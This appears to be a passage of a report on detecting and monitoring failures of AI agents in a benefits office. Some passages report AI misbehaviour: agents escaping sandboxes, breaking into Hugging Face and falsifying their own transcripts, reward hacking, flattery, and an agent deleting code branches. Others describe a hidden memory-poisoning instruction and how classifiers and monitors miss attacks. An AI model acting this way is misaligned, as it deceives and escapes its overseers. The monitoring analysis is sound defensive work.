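Who&When, published by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues in the same year, contains 184 failed runs. For each run, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. CatchBench uses 126 of these runs to test how well detectors find that step. The best detector, GPT-5.5, identified it in 45% of runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. The best method based on the structure of the run, without a language model, did so in 21%. In a separate test,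 the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

The best current detectors still miss the decisive step in about half of these runs, which have a median of only about ten steps. Longer runs are probably harder. But a detector's wrong answer may be less wrong than it seems, because a run can contain several bad steps and people marked only one. Wang and colleagues' annotator often chose a step earlier than the marked one, usually because the plan already contained the mistaken assumption and the marked step merely acted on it.

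Some Who&When labels also misidentify the cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues searched the raw text of all 184 runs and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21, the human labels blamed an agent other than the one whose request had failed, so a detector could score well on those runs by repeating the mistake. All 26 are among the 58 hand-built runs that CatchBench leaves out, so its 45% figure is unaffected.

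### Warning before the run ends

CatchBench also tests whether a detector can predict failure from part of a run. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The best detector reached an AUC of 0.82 on SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks, and 0.65 on tau-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines and shops. If warning scores followed the normal distributions of signal detection theory, a detector that flagged 5% of successful runs would catch about 36% of failures at an AUC of 0.82 and about 14% at 0.65.

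Even the higher figure is a generous estimate of early warning. It averages results taken after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the run, so one of the four measurements comes after the run has ended. The fractions are also of the run's final length, which nobody knows while it is still going.

Zhao and colleagues warn that detectors may score well by using shortcuts in the data. Failed runs in SWE-Gym tend to be shorter, so a detector can do well there by measuring size. Adding information about which steps depend on which seemed to raise the AUC for finished runs by 0.147 when they controlled for run size only linearly. With a more flexible control for size, the change was −0.005, indistinguishable from zero. On tau-bench, where size is a weak predictor of failure, the gain was about 0.045 with either control.

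They found a simpler shortcut in a test of whether agents have more permissions than they need. In one of the six data sources, the required tool always comes first in the list, so a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest gets a perfect score without using the tools' names. An organisation that tests a detector on its own runs can check for similar flaws by first trying rules based only on length or order.

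### Do stronger models shrink the problem or move it?

Some researchers expect compounding errors to become rarer as models improve. Under the chain formula, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the chains a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues also found that when models used reasoning, earlier errors no longer made new ones more likely. Evaluations in 2026 also show rapid progress. METR (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some tasks that no earlier public model it tested could. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

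Others expect the errors to reappear in longer tasks, since people give better models more to do. If a model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step and its users double the length of its tasks from 100 to 200 steps, the chance of success stays at 37%. The failures may also become harder to diagnose, because more steps separate the mistake from its effect.

The two predictions are compatible because the first is about a fixed task and the second is about the tasks people choose to assign. An organisation can test the first by rerunning the same tasks on each new model. To test the second, it has to sample real runs and count how many contain an early mistake that nobody corrected.

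It is less clear whether models improve as quickly at noticing mistakes that nothing outside the model reveals. A programming agent can run its code and see an error message, but an agent that chooses the wrong research question may get no such signal. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out relevant information themselves. METR still saw signs of this in June 2026, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task. METR judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

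In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they found continued exponential progress on some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. These results don't measure compounding directly, since a model can fail such a task through one bad choice at the end. But later steps in a long project can build on poor judgement at the start.

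Liu argues that silent failures are inevitable in agents built on language models unless outside controls restrain them. In one test cited as evidence, data stayed consistent 87% of the time after two handovers, 52% after five and 24% after ten. Those figures fit a compounding loss of roughly 15% at each handover after the first. They show what happens when nobody repairs the errors, but they don't show that repair is impossible. Liu works for a company and proposes that company's own controls as the remedy.

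A stronger model might well use the birth certificate to get the household size right. The benefits office might then let it handle the whole claim, from the first letter to the payment, without an officer reading each draft. The model would be less likely to get the household size wrong, but if it did, the error could affect the payment and every later review before anyone looked at the file.

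## Do the classes hold up as a classification?

An office that discovered such a payment might struggle to classify the failure, because nobody designed the six classes to fit together. It is a compounding error, since the later steps built on a wrong household size. But the payment also went out because nobody read the file, so the office might blame weak human review instead.

A failure taxonomy should cover the failures that matter. Badagi and colleagues point out that without a taxonomy, engineers write tests for whatever failures they happen to think of. Two people who read the same incident report should also give it the same label, and the label should help them choose a remedy. Bajaj, whose six classes follow the layers of a system, argues that a taxonomy that can't guide repairs has no operational value, even if its labels are correct.

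### Classes built on different features

The classes are based on different criteria, so one incident can belong to several of them. A normative failure is a kind of wrong, an injected instruction is a cause, and drift and compounding errors are patterns over time. Declining vigilance is a condition of the person doing the checking, and divided harm is a way of spreading a harm across outputs.

This overlap makes it harder for two people to agree. Nobody has measured agreement on these six classes, but the test is simple. Two people sort the same incidents separately, and Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

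kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 incidents. If both use all six classes equally often, they would agree on about 17% by chance, and kappa is 0.64. If both put 60% of the incidents under drift and 8% under each of the other classes, they would agree on about 39% by chance, and kappa is 0.51.

In some of the 30 disagreements, nobody would be wrong, because both labels fit. The office could avoid these by recording each feature separately: the wrong done, the cause, the pattern over time and the state of the reviewer. That would give a fuller description of the failure and probably improve agreement, but it wouldn't show the office what to do first.

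### Sorting by missing evidence

The classes make more sense when sorted by the evidence that a single output lacks, because each kind of missing evidence leads fairly directly to a detection method.

Sorting this way has problems too. Detecting some failures takes two kinds of evidence, and which evidence is missing depends on who is looking. If a supplier quietly compresses its model, the supplier has a record of the change but the office has only the outputs, so the two organisations would label the same failure differently.

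The office may be able to detect a failure without knowing how to repair it. An outdated income limit and a compressed model could both raise the error rate in the same labelled sample. The office would fix the first by updating its rules and the second by changing models. When people disagree about whether a letter wrongs someone, more evidence may not settle which standard applies.

Deceptive systems are harder still. Rao and colleagues cite concerns that an AI system could behave differently when it knows it is being monitored. The missing evidence would then be how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, which more runs that it recognises as monitored won't provide.

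Missing evidence is therefore a good basis for choosing a detector, but the office should record the cause separately to choose a repair.

### A planted instruction that acts weeks later

Suppose an applicant uploads a document in March with a hidden instruction for the assistant to remember that payslips from one employer never need a second check. The assistant saves this as a note in the memory it keeps between sessions. In May, it approves a different applicant based on a forged payslip in that employer's name. The May documents contain no hidden text, and the May trace shows only that the assistant consulted its own note.

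Judged by its cause, this is an injected instruction, but someone who noticed approvals rising for that employer could reasonably call it drift. An office that called it drift might restore an earlier version of the model, which would leave the note in memory. If the office instead treated it as an ordinary injection, it might scan the May documents and find nothing.

The missing evidence is the note's origin, so the office needs a record of which document led to each stored item. It can then delete the note and review every decision that used it. To prevent such failures, Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) suggests requiring outside validation of memory updates, limiting which parts of a system can access the memory, and controlling the format of stored items.

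*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures differently, by five dimensions of trust. It discusses prompt injection under safety and contaminated memory under privacy, where its example is one user's health data appearing in another user's session. A planted note that caused such a leak would fit under both safety and privacy.

### An update that makes answers more flattering

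Suppose the supplier updates the model, and the assistant starts praising applicants' reasons for appealing. It says nothing false, but people with hopeless cases feel encouraged and spend weeks on their appeals. This is both drift, because the model changed, and a normative failure, because the flattery wrongs the people it encourages.

Labeling the problem as drift suggests restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but that removes only the increase in flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery is common among models, so the previous version may also have been too flattering. Labeling the problem as normative suggests setting a standard for how much encouragement is appropriate and testing the assistant against it. But if the office runs that test only once, the next update could bring the problem back.

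The office can get both the standard and the history it needs by running the same flattery test on each version. Rao and colleagues place drift under one monitoring category and sycophancy under another. If an organisation gave those categories to separate teams, each team might assume the other was handling the update.

### A reviewer who trusts a coherent file

Suppose an officer has stopped opening the files after approving two hundred drafts in which the notes, the calculation and the letter always agreed. This is automation complacency, which falls under declining vigilance. It also involves compounding errors, because an early mistake can carry through every later step and leave all three in agreement.

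If the office only makes the officer more vigilant, the officer may still find nothing wrong with a consistent draft. Adding checks to the chain will make errors rarer, but on its own it may lead the officer to look even less.

Seeding drafts with two kinds of error can distinguish the causes. In the first, the letter contradicts its own calculation. In the second, the draft is internally consistent but contradicts the birth certificate in the file. An officer who misses both has probably stopped reading. One who catches only the first is reading the draft but not the file, and may need to see the documents before the draft.

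Microsoft's 2026 post *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* recommends writing the summary in an approval prompt from the agent's actual tool calls instead of from the agent's description. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that testing AI and people separately hides failures in how they work together. It proposes measuring how well people perform when the AI does well, moderately and badly.

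### How published schemes sort failures

Rao and colleagues at NIST propose six categories for what an organisation monitors: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They drafted categories from an initial 23 papers. They also gave the abstracts to three language models and asked for about six categories, so the final number is weak evidence that monitoring naturally divides into six parts. At the largest workshop, participants proposed their own categories before they saw the draft.

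Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments, but the report gives no figure for how often they agreed. It describes the categories as only "largely mutually exclusive".

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and covered a wider range of problems than other categories. Rao and colleagues say this could mean the subject is relatively underexplored. It could also reflect who came to the workshops. They cite another team's warning that useful monitoring methods may exist in research that uses different terms. Studies of vigilance in radiology and baggage screening are a good example.

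*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a Microsoft whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes. It sorts them by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are unique to AI agents or also occur in other AI systems. The team drew on tests of Microsoft's own agents, reviews within the company and interviews with outside developers. They left out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models unless using an agent adds something new. Knowing that a failure is unique to agents may help a researcher look for earlier work, but it doesn't tell an office how to fix the failure.

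In June 2026, Microsoft added seven categories after a year of testing that had confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others. One of the new categories covers material that an attacker introduces early in a session to bias later steps without triggering a safeguard at any single step. This category shares its cause with injected instructions and its pattern with compounding errors.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that publishes free security guidance. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe how hundreds of contributors and an expert review board produced the list of ten risks. The entries were written in response to incidents such as EchoLeak.

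The definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* mix principles of classification, as the six classes do. Memory poisoning is named after the part an attacker corrupts, and cascading failures after the way a fault spreads. According to SC Media, OWASP describes a cascading failure as the amplification of an initial defect, so a cascade needs a second label for where it began.

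The similarities between the Microsoft and OWASP schemes do not independently confirm either one. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, also served on OWASP's review board, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's work refers to OWASP's earlier guidance.

The table applies the published definitions to the three cases.

| Case | Six classes | NIST categories | Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy | OWASP list |
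|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in memory | Injected instruction | Security | Memory poisoning | Memory and context poisoning |
| Flattering update | Drift and normative failure | Functionality and human factors | No clear match; the closest is parasocial relationships | No clear match |
| Reviewer who trusts a coherent file | Declining vigilance and compounding error | Human factors | Closest: human-in-the-loop bypass | Human–agent trust exploitation, if someone abuses the trust |

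The schemes agree most on how to classify the attack. Failures that nobody intended, such as the update that made the model flatter users, fit poorly in the two security-focused lists.

### Failures that users don't mention

Another approach sorts failures by how they look in a conversation. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studies WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It calls a failure invisible if the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. This differs from a silent failure, which every deployed check misses.

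In the first version of the study, a language model tagged each conversation with signals such as false confidence, repetition or abandonment by the user. Fixed rules then turned the tags into eight types. In a "confidence trap", for example, the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The type called "the drift" means that the AI addresses a different goal from the user's, not that something changes over months.

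The first version, from March 2026, classed 78% of failures as invisible. A revised version, based on 100,000 conversations, puts the figure at 79%. Much of this high share comes from conversations with only one user message. These made up 63.5% of conversations in the first version, and they gave the user no chance to object to the reply. Among longer conversations, 54.7% of failures were invisible.

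Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between two AI models. Kappa was 0.81 to 0.84 when the models worked from prepared reports of the signals, and 0.52 to 0.62 when they worked from the raw transcripts. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding what happened in a conversation, before choosing a label. For the first version, Potts and Sudhof also each read 100 transcripts, but they could see the model's analysis as they read, which could have influenced their judgement.

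The most common type also changed between versions. In the first, it was "the drift", and users walked away in only 5.9% of failures. In the revised version, it is the "walkaway". The samples differ, but both come from WildChat, so the change in labelling method is probably the main reason.

In the first version, Claude Opus examined 1,044 failures and judged that 91% involved how the AI and the user interacted, such as the AI answering when it should have asked a question. Potts and Sudhof estimated that 94% of these would persist with a more capable model.

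The revised version replaces that estimate with an experiment. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the original single-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Applied to these requests, the earlier estimate implies a failure rate of about 36% even if the newer models avoided every other kind of failure.

The fall may be somewhat overstated, because Opus 4.6 was both a grader and one of the models under test, and a grader may miss mistakes it would make itself. The experiment also did not cover long conversations. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that nearly all such failures would persist.

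### What the six classes leave out

Many of these invisible failures are simply wrong answers that the user didn't notice but the grader found by reading the conversation, which was often a single request and reply. None of the six classes covers an error that a competent check of one output would catch if anyone ran it. Such errors could easily outnumber all the others, and the remedy may simply be to check more outputs.

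Infrastructure faults also fit the classes poorly. Rao and colleagues give them their own category, operational monitoring, and note that records scattered across many servers make them hard to trace. Unlike an outage, the routing error that sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers was not obvious. That error counts as drift because the service had worked properly before. If the same fault had existed from the first day, there would have been no earlier period to compare it with.

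Training can go wrong in a similar way. Bajaj describes models that learn to score well on an automated quality measure while becoming less useful to people. Bajaj also describes test results that are inflated because the test questions were in the training data. An office that buys such a model may see steady performance from the start, and would discover that the advertised scores were too high only by running a new test on its own cases.

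## Running the detection methods together

A benefits office can't know in advance which failures its AI assistant will have, so it needs methods for all six classes at once. Each method takes up people's time and raises false alarms, and two methods can miss the same cases.

### A monitoring plan for the office

The plan below assumes that the office makes 100 decisions a day from about 300 documents. It measures effort by the number of cases people review and the number of reruns, which are requests the office sends to the assistant again.

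| Failure | What to log | Method and how often | Who gets the alarm, and what they may stop | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative failure | Every decision with its reason; complaints and appeals; applicants' groups, where the law allows it | Paired test on 600 past applications every quarter; error rates by group every quarter | Equality officer; may suspend an optional step, such as asking for a second payslip | 1,200 reruns a quarter |
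| Injected instructions | The source of each piece of text; every tool call | Scan of every document; reruns with and without any suspicious passage | Security officer; may hold the claim and remove the document | About 3 flagged documents a day, with 10 reruns each |
| Divided harm | Questions and accounts, kept for 30 days | Weekly grouping of similar questions from all accounts | Fraud investigator; may pause an account's use of the assistant, but not the person's claim | 10 groups of questions a week |
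| Drift | Model version, inputs and decisions | Officers label 20 random decisions a day for a CUSUM chart; 600 saved cases rerun monthly and after every known change | Service manager; may restore an earlier version or return to manual drafting | 20 cases a day and 600 reruns a month |
| Declining vigilance | Officers' verdicts, reading times and the documents they open | 5 seeded errors and 5 drafts known to be sound, mixed into each day's work | Head of review; may cut an officer's caseload or require a second signature | 10 drafts a day |
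| Compounding errors | Each step's result, with its source and the source's date | A program checks identity, household size and income before later steps use them | Officer on the claim; may stop it and restart from the faulty step | About 6 held claims a day |

The daily reviews add up to about 39 cases, on top of the 100 drafts that officers already check. The estimate of 3 flagged documents is based on an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%. The estimate of 6 held claims is based on the assumption that each of the three program checks wrongly flags 2% of sound claims.

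If an officer decides the 20 random cases using only the case file, without seeing the assistant's drafts, the office can use the results to measure the assistant's error rate and compare it between groups. The same results also serve as a blind second review of the officers who signed those drafts.

If every method uses the same log, the service manager can also trace an unexplained rise in approvals to its source, such as the planted note about one employer's payslips.

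Research on monitoring AI agents covers some of these failures more than others. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating such systems by their main concern. Behaviour was the main concern of 105, and only 14 focused on whether a system stays valid over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts don't measure the quality of the evidence. Still, the office will find that researchers have tried fewer methods on agents for detecting drift than for checking behaviour.

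### About 1,010 alarms for 10 attacks

Three flagged documents a day are manageable. The same detector would overwhelm a national agency that receives 100,000 documents a day, 10 of them with injected instructions. If it catches 95% of the injected documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the daily number of alarms is

0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,010

On average, only 9.5 of these are real, so precision, the share of alarms that are real, is just under 1%. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours, and people would find about one injection for every nine hours of reading. People are also prone to miss rare targets like these.

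Catching more attacks would hardly improve precision, because a detector that caught all 10 would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real.

AI auditors that look for misbehaviour in agents' logs have the same problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. But they also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. Their precision would be lower wherever reward hacking was rarer.

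### Checking the flagged cases again

The agency could run a second, different check on the flagged documents, such as rerunning each request without the suspicious passage. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real injections and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. About 29 alarms a day would remain, 8.6 of them real, so precision would rise to 30%. The second check can use far more computation per document because it runs on 1,010 documents instead of 100,000. But the agency would miss about 1.5 injections a day instead of 0.5, because both checks have to flag a document.

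Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a real system of this kind. Before Claude Code runs a command that could do damage, a classifier quickly decides whether to block it, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the decision is to block, the same model checks the command again, this time reasoning before it answers. The table shows the results for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

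| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage would block about 9 of them along with 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, which raises precision from about 1% to 17%.

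The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

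### Ranking alarms and blocking what nobody can undo

If the agency can review only 100 alarms a day, it can start with those that could do the most damage. One way to rank them is to multiply the chance that an alarm is real by the number of people the failure would affect. A 1% chance of exposing 5,000 people's files scores 50, while a 20% chance of spoiling one letter scores 0.2. An attacker who knows the ranking can do a little damage many times, so the agency should also review a random sample of the low-ranked alarms.

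It can also decide which alarms need to stop an action. If 1 in 100 flagged documents would lead to an irreversible action, such as sending a file outside the agency, a person has to review only about 10 a day before the action happens. The rest can go ahead, and people can review them later.

In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without going through the classifier, since the user can review and reverse the edits. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually makes one more attempt without involving a person.

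Whether an action is reversible depends on who bears the delay. The benefits office can overturn a wrongful refusal on appeal, but the applicant may have lost their home by then. The office should therefore treat a refusal as an action that needs a person's approval, even though its computer system can easily reverse it.

### When two checks miss the same cases

Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If either check can raise an alarm, the system misses only the cases that both checks miss. How many that is depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones:

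share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is the share of faulty cases that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same cases. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

Two checks that each miss 10% would miss 1% together if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they would miss

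0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%

An agency that receives 10 injected documents a day would miss about 37 a year in the first case and about 200 in the second.

Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because two good models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error.

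Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade another's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as k correlated ones is

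k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

As k grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.6, so no number of judges with this correlation would match three independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the test items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

### Does a model from another company help?

Organisations often choose a checker from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open-weight models from five families. They trained probes to read from each model's internal state whether the model treated a claim as true, and counted how often two probes both classified a false claim as true.

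With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The formula shows why the choice of family matters so little. If two checks each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each check's miss rate to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%. An office should therefore choose its second checker mainly for accuracy.

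Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The office could ask two checkers, separately, whether a household has more than two people and whether it has two or fewer. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't detect cases where both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

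Another option is to use checks that rely on different evidence or a different method. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results before the classifier reads the record. The agent's arguments then can't influence the classifier's decision to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach the classifier. A separate probe scans the tool results. However, the classifier can't distinguish details the agent found in a document from details it made up.

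*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) splits the job of checking a record of events between a language model and a logic program. The model only labels events, such as "officer approved" or "payment sent". The program then checks the sequence against a rule, such as that no payment above $10,000 goes out without a person's authorisation. With this split, even small models matched or outperformed leading models that judged the whole record alone. Language models became less accurate as the events got further apart and the number of rules grew, but the program doesn't have this problem. A wrong label still leads to a wrong verdict, and the method works only for rules that someone can state precisely.

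A second check adds little if it rarely catches anything, even when its misses are independent of the first check's. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both missed 110 of the 1,053. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.09, but adding the testers to the classifier would have reduced the share missed from 11.0% to just 10.4%.

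### AI checkers and limited human time

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models organisations as verifying a task only if checking it costs less than they are willing to spend. AI checkers lower the cost, so more work counts as verified. But the paper argues that if the checker makes the same errors as the system it checks, true reliability can fall while the measured share of verified work looks stable.

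Suppose an agency makes 2,000 decisions a week, 5% of them wrong, and officers check them all and catch 80% of the errors. That leaves 20 wrong decisions, or 1%. The agency then expands to 10,000 decisions a week, still 5% of them wrong, and has an AI checker review them all. The checker shares many of the assistant's weaknesses and catches only 40% of the errors, which leaves 300 wrong decisions, or 3%. The agency's statistics would show 100% of decisions checked both times.

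Catalini and colleagues sketch this argument in equations, without data, and assume that shared errors are large. The correlations others have measured make the mechanism plausible but don't show that reliability is falling in practice.

The same example supports using AI checkers. If officers still had time to check only 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 decisions, 420 wrong ones would remain, compared with 300 using the AI checker. Using both would leave about 250, if their misses are independent. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect verification to shift from checking everything to sampling and triage, because human time can't grow as fast as the work.

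An investigation in 2026 shows how much there can be to read. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR then investigated. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all. METR spent about $400,000 using AI to analyse them, and had doubts about its AI's reliability.

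Whether an AI checker is an improvement also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic says that running the agent with its classifier is much safer than running it without checks, but arguably worse than having a person carefully approve every action.

An organisation can find out how reliable its AI checker is by having people review a random sample of the decisions the checker passes. If they find no errors in 300 decisions, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed decisions are wrong, provided the reviewers would have noticed any errors. It should report this upper limit on the error rate instead of the share of decisions checked.

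### Testing the monitors

A monitor can only catch failures while it is running. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the system wasn't running at the time. Partial coverage also lowers the detection rate. A detector that catches 95% of attacks in the traffic it covers, but covers only 60% of the traffic, catches 57% of attacks overall.

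The monitor also needs records that the agent can't alter. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. So a program outside the agent's control should write the log, and a test should include an attempt to change that log.

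monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test separate claims about monitoring. These include whether monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents, whether they would detect an agent that went rogue, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust.

Planted faults can test the monitors as well as the officers. The benefits office could hide an instruction in a fictitious payslip, give the assistant an out-of-date household form, or spread thirty related questions over several test accounts. With 100 planted faults, a catch rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The office has to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

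Testing each check separately doesn't show how often they miss the same faults, so the office should run the same planted faults through all of them. If two checks each miss 10% of 200 planted faults, about 2 faults will get past both when the misses are independent, and about 11 when the correlation between misses is 0.5.

Real failures make good test cases too. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents overstepped, such as by deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and sent about 1,000 moderate alerts to people. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor catches subtle failures.

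Once developers adjust a monitor to catch cases it missed, those cases no longer show how well it handles new ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore withheld some of its attacks on Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that combines such tests. It has four automated layers followed by a human response. The automated layers are: probes on the model's internal state, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system.

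A test should continue until someone has acted on the alarm. The benefits office could plant a fault in a fictitious claim late on a Friday and check whether anyone stops the claim before the payment is due on Monday. Safeguards can also cause failures. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the content filter stopped an agent and other software supplied a made-up answer.
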